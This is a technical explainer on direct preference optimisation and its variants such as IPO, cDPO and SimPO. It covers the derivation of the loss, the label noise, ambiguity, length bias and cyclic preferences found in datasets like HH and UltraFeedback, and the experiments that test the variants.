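# Variants of direct preference optimisation and the dataset faults they correct

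## What does direct preference optimisation do, and what does it assume about its data?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, and a person (or, often now, another language model) has marked the better one. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO aims for the same optimum with a single supervised loss on a fixed dataset.

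The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Those models are small and old by now, but developers still use the method. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists three models from late 2025 that were trained with DPO or a close variant: Olmo 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. He thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one.

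DPO trains the model only on preference pairs, so the model also learns their errors and quirks. Researchers have since published many variants, which often change one part of the loss to compensate for a fault in the data. To understand which part they change and why, the reader needs the derivation of the loss.

### Pairs, rewards and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). A language model π gives every answer y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or word pieces. The answer's log-probability is therefore a sum with one term per token. No term is above zero, so a long answer usually has a very negative log-probability.

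To connect the marks in the data with some notion of quality, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the probabilities.

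Maximising reward alone would be a bad idea. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a language model that chases the score without restraint can drift away from such text or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the supervised fine-tuned one from which training starts. (Where no such model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers.) The goal is to find the π that maximises

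average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

with the average taken over prompts and over the answers that π itself produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as π favours answers that the reference finds unlikely. The number β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference.

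### From the goal to the loss

For any given reward, the best model under this goal has a known formula. Dividing the goal by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β))]. That looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing the denominator by its own sum, Z(x), repairs this and leaves behind only a term, −log Z(x), on which π has no influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal model is

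π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimum is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted according to its reward. At β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the others by about 2.7.

The formula is no use for training as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues' step was to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

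r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same in both rewards and cancels. The probability of a preference then depends only on the log-probabilities of the two answers under two models.

Putting the model under training, π, in the place of the optimal one gives the two quantities on which the rest of the subject turns. The log-ratio gap is

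h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

which measures how much more than the reference the trained model favours the chosen answer. The margin is z = βh. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of the recorded preference is σ(z), and making the recorded preferences as probable as possible means minimising the average over all pairs of

−log σ(z).

In this DPO loss, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward, the score that the trained model in effect assigns to an answer, and z is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues proved that rewards can be restricted to this form without losing generality. As long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function has an equivalent of this form, differing by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

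### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss for a single pair is

−β · σ(−z) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

A step of gradient descent raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, and the factor σ(−z), which lies between 0 and 1, scales the size of both changes. The factor is close to 1 when the implicit reward puts the rejected answer far ahead and close to 0 when it puts the chosen answer far ahead, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. This weighting seems to be important in practice, since Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without it can make the model degenerate.

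Take one pair with made-up log-probabilities, some way into training, at β = 0.1 (the default in the original paper).

| Answer | log π_ref | log π | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, y_w | −60 | −58 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected, y_l | −55 | −57 | −2 | −0.2 |

The log-ratio gap is h = 2 − (−2) = 4, and the margin is z = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The implied probability that an annotator prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60. The loss is −log 0.60 ≈ 0.51, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40. At the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical, every pair has h = 0, a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5, so training has made a little progress on this pair. If the gap had moved in the wrong direction, to h = −20, the weight would be 0.88. At h = 30 it would be 0.05.

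A pair counts as "ranked correctly" when the implicit reward favours the chosen answer, even if the trained model is still more likely to write the rejected one. In this example, the rejected answer has a log-probability of −57 and the chosen answer −58, so the model is about 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected answer. DPO scores the change from the reference model, which strongly favoured the rejected answer here.

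The loss also doesn't determine the two answers' probabilities, because it depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Log-ratios of −6 and −10 give the same h = 4 as in the table, even though both answers have become less probable than under the reference. Lambert points to a training run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen answers gradually fell.

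The KL penalty shaped the derivation of the DPO loss but is not a separate term in it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not throughout training. The true KL divergence is also an average over answers that the trained model writes, while the DPO loss covers only answers in the dataset. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, found through analysis and experiments that the restraint from a fixed dataset generally differs from the KL divergence in the original goal. β therefore restrains the model less tightly than the derivation suggests.

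### What this assumes about the data

The derivation is exact if the pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them. Real preference data must meet several conditions for that to be true, and the loss includes no check for any of them.

One assumption is that the labels are correct. Suppose the annotator in the worked example had clicked on the wrong answer, swapping y_w and y_l. The margin becomes −0.4, the loss rises to 0.91 and the gradient weight rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The better the model already is on a mislabelled pair, the larger this weight becomes. DPO cannot distinguish such pairs from those the model has yet to learn, because both have low margins.

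DPO also uses a single label in place of the full preference probability. Suppose three quarters of annotators would prefer y_w. If a hundred independent labels on that pair split about 75 to 25, the average loss would be smallest where σ(z) = 0.75, at z ≈ 1.1 and h ≈ 11. A single label is equivalent to a preference probability of 1, so the loss −log σ(z) keeps falling as z grows, and the gradient weight shrinks without ever reaching zero. Tang and colleagues compare this to logistic regression, which pushes its predictions towards infinity when a classifier can separate the examples perfectly. Nothing in the pair's own loss limits the gap, though training on other pairs can, because they all train the same network weights.

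Both of these depend on the assumption that a single scale of quality exists. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, separate two approximations in RLHF. The first is that scores for individual answers can replace pairwise preferences, and the second is that a reward model trained on those scores carries over to new answers. DPO avoids the second by removing the reward model, but it keeps the first. Raheja and Pochhi give two ways in which the first approximation fails. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators can also disagree, and one reward function then has to represent all of them. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that this often skews the model towards the majority's preferences.

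DPO also applies the same form of loss to every pair, whether one answer is correct and the other is dangerous nonsense or the two are so close that the annotator chose almost at random. The gradient weight varies from pair to pair, but it depends on how the model currently ranks the answers, not on how much better the chosen one is. Liu and colleagues list this insensitivity to how distinguishable two answers are among DPO's key limitations.

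The last assumption is that an answer's length carries no signal apart from its quality. DPO has no term for length, so if annotators tend to pick the longer answer, training can lower the loss by making long answers more probable, whether or not they are better. Summing each log-ratio over tokens may add to this effect, because a longer answer has more terms that can contribute to a large gap. To express a 95% preference at β = 0.1, h has to reach about 29, which means shifting the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of about six trillion. That takes a change of only about 0.1 log units per token over a 300-token answer, but nearly 3 per token over a ten-token answer.

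### Where a variant can intervene

Most variants of direct preference optimisation change the function applied to βh in the loss −log σ(βh), the target value of h, or the log-probabilities used to compute h.

The loss function can be chosen more freely than the derivation suggests. Predicting which of two answers won is binary classification, and Tang and colleagues show that any convex classification loss f(z) works if it slopes downwards at z = 0. DPO uses the logistic loss. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), gives a method called SLiC, in which a pair stops contributing to the gradient once z reaches 1. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) keep the logistic loss but combine its value for the recorded pair with its value for the reversed pair to allow for flipped labels.

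Changing the function generally moves its minimum, so the choice of function partly determines where h settles. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* by writing many of these losses as a distance between the gap in implicit reward and a target gap. In DPO the target gap is infinite. In conservative DPO, which uses label smoothing, it is the log-odds of the assumed label accuracy. An assumed accuracy of 90% gives z ≈ 2.2, or h ≈ 22 at β = 0.1.

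Other methods set a target for h directly. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives every pair the same finite target, h = 1/(2β). Varying the target from pair to pair restores information about how much better the chosen answer is. REBEL (regression to relative rewards) fits h to a measured difference in reward. Offset DPO keeps the sigmoid and requires the chosen answer to win by a margin that grows with the strength of the preference.

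Redefining the log-probabilities is a more fundamental change because it alters the model's implicit reward. *SimPO* (2024) starts from the mismatch in the worked example, where the implicit reward was higher for one answer and the model's actual probability was higher for the other. It drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which removes the direct effect of length. It also adds a fixed margin by which the chosen answer's score must exceed the rejected answer's. Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO) makes a smaller change, keeping the original log-ratios and adjusting z for the difference in length between the two answers.

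## What is wrong with preference datasets?

Tests of DPO and its variants repeatedly use four datasets, whose labels come from different sources. Anthropic's helpful–harmless data (HH) contains conversations with an AI assistant, each with two candidate replies, and human annotators marked the better one. TL;DR contains Reddit posts, each with several short summaries that people compared. For UltraFeedback, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For DPO, researchers commonly use a "binarised" version that keeps two of the four answers as chosen and rejected. HelpSteer2 (usually just HelpSteer) contains human ratings of each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.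 Researchers can turn these into preference pairs by comparing average ratings.

### Mistakes and minority views

A label that most people would reject may be a mistake, or it may accurately record a minority preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preference ambiguity separately from label noise because one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, and neither is wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* also models mislabelling and uncertainty as different sources of noise.

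It is hard to tell them apart from the labels alone. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and annotators record the opposite of what they think with probability ε, the flip rate. The probability that a label favours A is then

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Annotators will choose response A over response B 80% of the time if everyone prefers A but a fifth of choices are mistakes, or if nobody makes mistakes but a fifth of people prefer B. Two randomly chosen annotators would disagree on 32% of such pairs in both cases, so their agreement rate can't be used to distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference.

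The two cases need different responses, though. If the minority labels are mistakes, the model should learn without qualification that A is better, but if they are sincere, reversing them erases the opinion of a fifth of the population. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a noise-robust loss whose main new term is optimal when the model is completely confident in the answer the majority prefers. It keeps a small amount of the ordinary DPO loss, partly because DPO's softer optimum might avoid discrimination against minorities.

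Individual annotators are not very consistent, which limits how well asking the same person twice can separate slips from settled opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where one annotator gave two similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, the median annotator did this on more than half of their similar pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be justified because the prompts are not identical, but it seems unlikely that all of them are.

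Other causes are more mundane. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and low-effort or even adversarial feedback. When a language model or reward model does the labelling, its errors also enter the data.

### Where the 20–40% noise figure comes from

Liang and colleagues write that many recent studies have observed preference noise of 20–40%, with both human and AI annotators. They count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. They cite seven studies. One of these, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), collected noise rates from the other six. The six introduced the MT-Bench evaluation, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), Llama 2, UltraFeedback, SLiC-HF and Nash learning from human feedback. Gao and colleagues took the following rates from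 them.

| Who or what gave the preference | Data | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| AI judges | TL;DR | 22% |
| AI judges | HH | 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT comparisons | 35% |
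| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

Only the MT-Bench row concerns human annotators, and MT-Bench is not one of the four datasets above. The other rows show how often an automatic labeller disagreed with a reference preference. For HH and TL;DR, that reference appears to be the recorded human label. The 28% mismatch on HH could therefore come from any mix of mistakes by the AI judge, mistakes by the annotators and honest disagreement.

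The 20–40% range is better read as how often labellers disagree than as the share of labels that are wrong. If two labellers made independent mistakes at the same rate, 20–40% disagreement would mean that each was wrong only about 11–28% of the time.

### What audits of the labels found

More recent audits have checked individual labels, nearly always with another model. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the reward model FsfairX to score both answers in every pair of five open datasets. The chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two broader mixtures. It did so more often in the fifth dataset, which contains code pairs, perhaps because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful explanation.

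FsfairX's developers trained it on UltraFeedback and HH, among other data. I would expect it to favour UltraFeedback's labels as a result, which makes the mismatch more striking. Djuhera and colleagues also scored the two mixtures with a second reward model and found similar distributions of score differences, but with more extreme values in both directions.

*RLTHF* (2025) reports that a model trained on preferences contradicted 25% of the human labels in HH and 20% in TL;DR. DPO gave better results after the researchers reversed those labels, which suggests that most of them had been wrong.

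*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits the HH test split, which has 8,552 pairs, using an automatic score to flag 450 unusual ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the labels to be at fault in 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of a random comparison group. The random group's rate is more useful for estimating noise across the dataset.

They then repeated the check with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three models agreed on 60–68% of pairs. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors, but at least two models confirmed only 118, and all three confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. Estimates of HH's error rate therefore range from about 18% to 30%, depending on the checker, and no checker has been shown to be accurate enough to settle the figure.

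### How much damage noise does

To measure the effect of label errors, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they usually add the errors themselves. Gao and colleagues trained a small T5 model (770 million parameters) with DPO on pairs of its own outputs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the original preferences, defined the correct label for every pair and later scored the trained model's answers. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels in three ways: flipping them at random, making flips more likely when the two answers were close in quality, and deriving labels from rewards with random errors added.

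Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points reduced the win rate over the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20–30 points. The often-repeated claim that 10 points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, which Liang and colleagues also cite, comes from this higher range. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, the trained model won less than half of its comparisons with the starting model. The three types of noise did about equal harm at equal rates.

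Liang and colleagues ran a similar test of DPO on a larger model, Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Labels flipped at random | UltraFeedback: win rate | TL;DR: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 63.0% |
| 20% | 86.2% | 56.8% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 49.6% |

The columns are not directly comparable. The UltraFeedback model was compared with text-davinci-003, a weak model that may hide some of the damage, while the TL;DR model was compared with the dataset's chosen summaries. The artificial errors were also added to data that already contained errors. If 20% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels would leave 32% wrong.

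Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs has become a common test for new variants. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, introduces a method for noisy and ambiguous pairs and swaps up to 30% of the pairs in its tests. Such experiments measure the harm from labelling mistakes reasonably well, but they can't measure the effect on people with minority preferences, because they treat every pair as having one correct answer and count a sincere minority label as an error.

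### What a single label leaves out

Even a dataset without mistakes loses information when it keeps only one label per pair, and DPO then treats that label as certain. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a label as a single random draw from the true preference probability. If 80% of people prefer the same answer in each of a hundred pairs, about 80 labels will record the majority's choice and 20 the minority's, and no label will show that opinion was split.

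Several votes on the same pair would give a direct estimate of how preferences split. Kim and colleagues also suggest querying an AI judge repeatedly, or converting reward scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model. Their variant, DPO-PRO, penalises a model for being confident where the preference is uncertain. When the data contains only one yes-or-no label per pair, the split isn't recorded, and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO unless the developer softens the labels by hand.

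The strength of a preference is separate from the share of people who hold it. For example, everyone might agree that one answer is slightly better. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer contain graded scores that a developer could use to estimate how much better one answer is, but standard DPO doesn't use them. HH has no graded scores.

Near-ties, pairs whose answers are about equally good, are common enough in preference datasets to be a problem. Djuhera and colleagues found UltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4 had given both answers the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary. In HelpSteer, the differences between paired answers' reward-model scores clustered around zero, which suggests that many pairs contain answers of similar quality. The clustering is partly because Djuhera and colleagues built the pairs by comparing mean ratings.

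Near-ties also make real mistakes harder to find. One way to find wrong labels is to look for pairs with a high loss. Liang and colleagues calculated that, with 30% of labels flipped and true preferences of 60%, this works reliably only once a DPO model's predicted probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values.

Cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) can arise even when every label is correct. DPO's margins are differences in implicit reward, so the three margins around a cycle add up to zero and cannot all be positive. If the dataset contains equal numbers of all three preferences, DPO's loss is lowest when every margin is zero, which means the three answers have equal implicit reward.

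The format of most datasets hides preference cycles. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer give each answer an average score, which puts all the answers on one scale before anyone pairs them, and HH has only two replies per conversation, too few for a cycle. TL;DR could contain cycles because it has several summaries per post. IPO's objective does not need a single scale because it averages preference probabilities. But its loss still depends on the log-ratio gap h, so the trained model cannot represent a cycle either.

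### Longer answers win slightly more often

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the two human-labelled datasets.

| Dataset | Chosen: mean (median) tokens | Rejected: mean (median) tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 79.6 (57) | 75.7 (51) |
| TL;DR | 37.9 (36) | 35.2 (34) |

Chosen answers are on average about 5% longer than rejected ones in HH and 8% longer in TL;DR. The standard deviations in TL;DR are about 14 tokens, so if the two lengths were independent and normally distributed, the chosen answer would be longer in roughly 56% of pairs. The true share would be higher if summaries of the same post tend to have similar lengths. The same calculation would be less reliable for HH, where a few very long replies pull the mean far above the median.

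A longer answer can be better because it contains more useful information, so a gap of this size does not prove bias. But training can turn even a small gap into much longer answers.

The risk is probably greater where GPT-4 supplies the labels, as in UltraFeedback. Park and colleagues cite earlier work that compared 13-billion-parameter models with text-davinci-003 and found a correlation of 0.96 between win rate and the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. HelpSteer has a more avoidable problem. Verbosity is one of its five ratings, so a simple average rewards wordiness.

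### Which variants address which fault

Developers can clean the data before training, and *Clean First, Align Later* compares 13 methods for doing so. The variants below change the training method instead. Some appear twice because they treat errors and ambiguity in the same way. IPO addresses cycles only in its objective.

| Fault in the data | Variants aimed at it |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | cDPO, rDPO, ROPO, RE-PO, PLC-DPO |
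| Split or ambiguous preferences recorded as certain | IPO, cDPO, DPO-PRO, PLC-DPO |
| Lost preference strength, including near-ties | REBEL, offset DPO |
| Longer chosen answers | R-DPO, SimPO |
| Cyclic preferences | IPO (in part) |

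## What does IPO change, and why?

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, so training aims for a finite gap between the two answers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed it after working out how DPO treats preferences that are certain, or that look certain because the dataset has only one label per pair.

### When one answer always wins

Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a 100% chance of winning only if the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B), is infinite. The optimal model multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). An infinite difference is still infinite after division by β, so B's probability goes to zero however large β is.

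β is the only setting in the DPO loss that keeps the trained model close to the reference, and it starts to lose its effect well before preferences become unanimous. A 90% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2, a 99% preference to 4.6 and a 99.9% preference to 6.9. To allow the same shift in odds at 99.9% as at 90%, a developer would have to roughly triple β.

Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples can make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent annotators will all choose A about half the time. With a single annotator, the recorded share preferring A is always 0% or 100%. If each answer appears in only one pair, as is common in preference datasets, DPO's exact optimum gives every rejected answer zero probability.

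Real training runs stop long before that point, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the overfitting. But the number of training steps, more than β, then determines how far the model moves from the reference model.

### Why a separate reward model helps

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF may be more robust than DPO in practice because its reward model underfits. Fitting labels that always favour one response over another would require infinite rewards, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. In theory, RLHF could fail in the same way as DPO, since it fits the Bradley–Terry model to the same labels. They prove that the two methods share an optimum whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimum, whether or not people's preferences follow that model.

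For example, suppose the reward model learns a reward difference of 3 between two answers. That difference stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so the KL penalty works as intended. Raising β from 1 to 10 reduces the shift in the odds between the answers from a factor of about 20 to a factor of 1.35.

DPO has no separate reward model, so it can fit the labels more closely only by widening the gap from the reference. The argument that reward models underfit is based on how people train them in practice, and a reward model trained hard enough on labels with no uncertainty would presumably cause the same problem.

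### The general objective

To compare the methods, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote down a more general goal, which they call Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). It looks for the model π that maximises

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The model being trained writes y, and y′ comes from μ, the source of the answers in the dataset. Ψ can be any function that never decreases.

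If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting Ψ(q) to the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), gives back RLHF and DPO. Under that model, the probability that y is preferred to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), and its log-odds are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and the constant does not affect which model is best.

The log-odds have no upper limit, which is why the rewards can be infinite. They also give a large weight to tiny gains near certainty. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.33% increases the log-odds as much as raising one from 50% to 60%.

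IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The quantity to maximise is then the probability that the model's answer beats an answer from μ, minus the KL penalty. Let w(y) be the average probability that y beats an answer from μ. This win rate now takes the place of the reward, and the optimal model is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(w(y)/β).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy shifts the relative odds of two answers by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 1.1 at β = 10, however one-sided the labels are. Other bounded functions would also keep the penalty effective, but the identity is simple to interpret and gives a simple loss. The identity also makes the Bradley–Terry assumption unnecessary, since every answer has a win rate even when preferences are cyclic.

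### From win rates to single labels

A developer could estimate the win rates with a separate model and maximise them by reinforcement learning, but that would bring back the machinery that DPO removed. IPO avoids it with a derivation that starts like DPO's. For two answers y and y′, the formula for the optimal model gives

log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)] = (w(y) − w(y′))/β.

The left side is the log-ratio gap h for the optimal model. Training could therefore minimise the squared difference between the current model's h and the right side, averaged over pairs of answers from μ. If μ and the reference model can produce the same set of answers, π* is the only minimum of this loss among models that also cover that set.

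The dataset does not contain win rates, though. It contains one comparison between y and y′. IPO replaces w(y) − w(y′) with a label I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, and minimises the average of

(h − I/β)².

This looks wrong for an individual pair, because two equally good answers have a difference in win rates of 0, but the average of I is 0.5. The errors cancel only across the whole dataset, as the following steps show.

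Expanding the square gives h², a cross-term proportional to h·I, and a term that does not involve the model. Only the cross-term needs checking. If a(y) denotes log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], then h = a(y) − a(y′).

- Averaging a(y)·I over opponents y′ gives a(y)·w(y), because I is 1 exactly when y wins.
- Averaging a(y′)·I over opponents y gives a(y′)·(1 − w(y′)), because I is 1 exactly when y′ loses.
- Both answers come from μ, so subtracting gives an overall average of a(y)·(2w(y) − 1).

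Replacing I with w(y) − w(y′) gives the same expression, because the average win rate of μ against itself is one half. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant and have the same gradient, so a single win-or-lose label per pair is enough. Across many pairs, the labels supply the win rates without anyone having to calculate them.

Each recorded preference can also enter the loss in both orders, once with the chosen answer first (I = 1) and once with the rejected answer first (I = 0). Swapping the order only changes the sign of h. The average of the two terms is

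½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant,

where h is again the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss, **(h − 1/(2β))²**. The target 1/(2β) is halfway between the 1/β that a win calls for and the 0 that a loss calls for. Using both orders also reduces the variance of the estimate.

Multiplying the loss by β gives βh² − h plus a constant, and leaves the minimum where it was. The code for *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an equivalent form. The −h term pushes the gap h up in favour of the chosen answer with constant force, while βh² pulls it back towards zero with a force that grows with the gap. The two forces balance at h = 1/(2β). Past that point IPO narrows the gap, whereas DPO keeps pushing it wider, though with less and less force.

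Papers use different versions of the IPO loss, so it helps to check which one each uses before comparing them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it as (βh − 1/2)², which has the same minimum as the original. Raheja and Pochhi write (βh − 1)², which doubles the target for h (from 5 to 10 at β = 0.1). They also use the name ΨPO for any convex function of the margin, rather than for a function of preference probabilities.

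The proof also assumes that both answers are drawn independently from the same source. The binarised version of UltraFeedback violates this assumption because its makers paired the answers after GPT-4 had scored them. IPO still runs on such data, but its optimum can no longer be interpreted exactly as a win rate.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives a version of the loss without this restriction. It compares both y and y′ with a third answer drawn from μ and uses the difference between the two results as the label. That label is correct on average for every pair, regardless of where the pair came from. This requires two comparisons with the same third answer, which datasets of isolated pairs do not contain.

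### A worked case with two answers

Suppose a model can write only two answers, y₁ and y₂, and everyone prefers y₁. The reference model and μ both choose each answer half the time. When y₁ is compared with an answer drawn from μ, half the time that answer is also y₁, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, and half the time it is y₂, which y₁ always beats. y₁ therefore has a win rate of 3/4, and y₂ has a win rate of 1/4. The formula for the optimal model then gives y₁ a probability of σ(0.5/β).

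| β | Probability of y₁ under IPO | Under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1 |

The sampled loss gives the same probabilities. The reference model assigns y₁ and y₂ equal probability, so h is the log-odds of y₁ against y₂, and these probabilities follow from setting h to 1/(2β). A developer can still make the model follow a unanimous preference by choosing a small β.

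### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on bandit problems, in which a model chooses from a short list of actions without a prompt. For the three-action tests, the model consisted of just three numbers, one for each action, which a softmax turned into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs. The results hardly varied across ten random seeds.

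One dataset contained each possible pair of a, b and c once, with a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c. DPO put all its probability on a for every value of β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when β was large. With a uniform reference, the probability of a at the exact minimum of the IPO loss is 0.34 at β = 10, 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.1.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested an action, c, that never wins a comparison. They report that DPO drove its probability to zero at every β, while under IPO the drop depended on β. The dataset as printed compares only a and b, once in each direction. Neither loss would lower the probability of c on that data, so the printed list is probably a mistake. The concern is still realistic, because in a dataset with two answers per prompt, every rejected answer has one comparison and no wins.

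The last experiment had four actions and uncertain preferences. The first three formed a cycle: y₁ beat y₂ 99% of the time, y₂ beat y₃ 75% of the time, and y₃ beat y₁ 75% of the time. The fourth action, y₄, beat each of the others 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO chose y₄ and DPO chose y₁. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference, which the log-odds inflate.

The stated preferences don't seem to support that explanation. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks actions by their total wins, so DPO would also rank y₄ first. A small or uneven sample of comparisons might explain the result. I therefore give this experiment less weight than the one with a, b and c, where the theory and the training runs agree.

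The paper did not test IPO on any language model and leaves that to future work. Its experiments show that, on certain preferences, β can stop affecting the policy DPO learns if training runs for long enough. They do not show how much this matters for a network trained for a few passes over many thousands of different prompts.

### Online IPO and Nash equilibria

IPO's win rates depend on the mix of answers in the dataset. Suppose answer A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If 60% of the answers in the dataset are like B and 20% each are like A and C, A has a win rate of 70%, B 50% and C 30%, so IPO favours A. If 60% were like C instead, and 20% each like A and B, IPO would favour B.

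Calandriello and colleagues removed this dependence by having the model write both answers during training. A separately trained preference model compares them, and the IPO loss stays the same. In the formula for the optimum, the current model now takes the place of μ:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(p(y ≻ π)/β),

where p(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats an answer from π itself.

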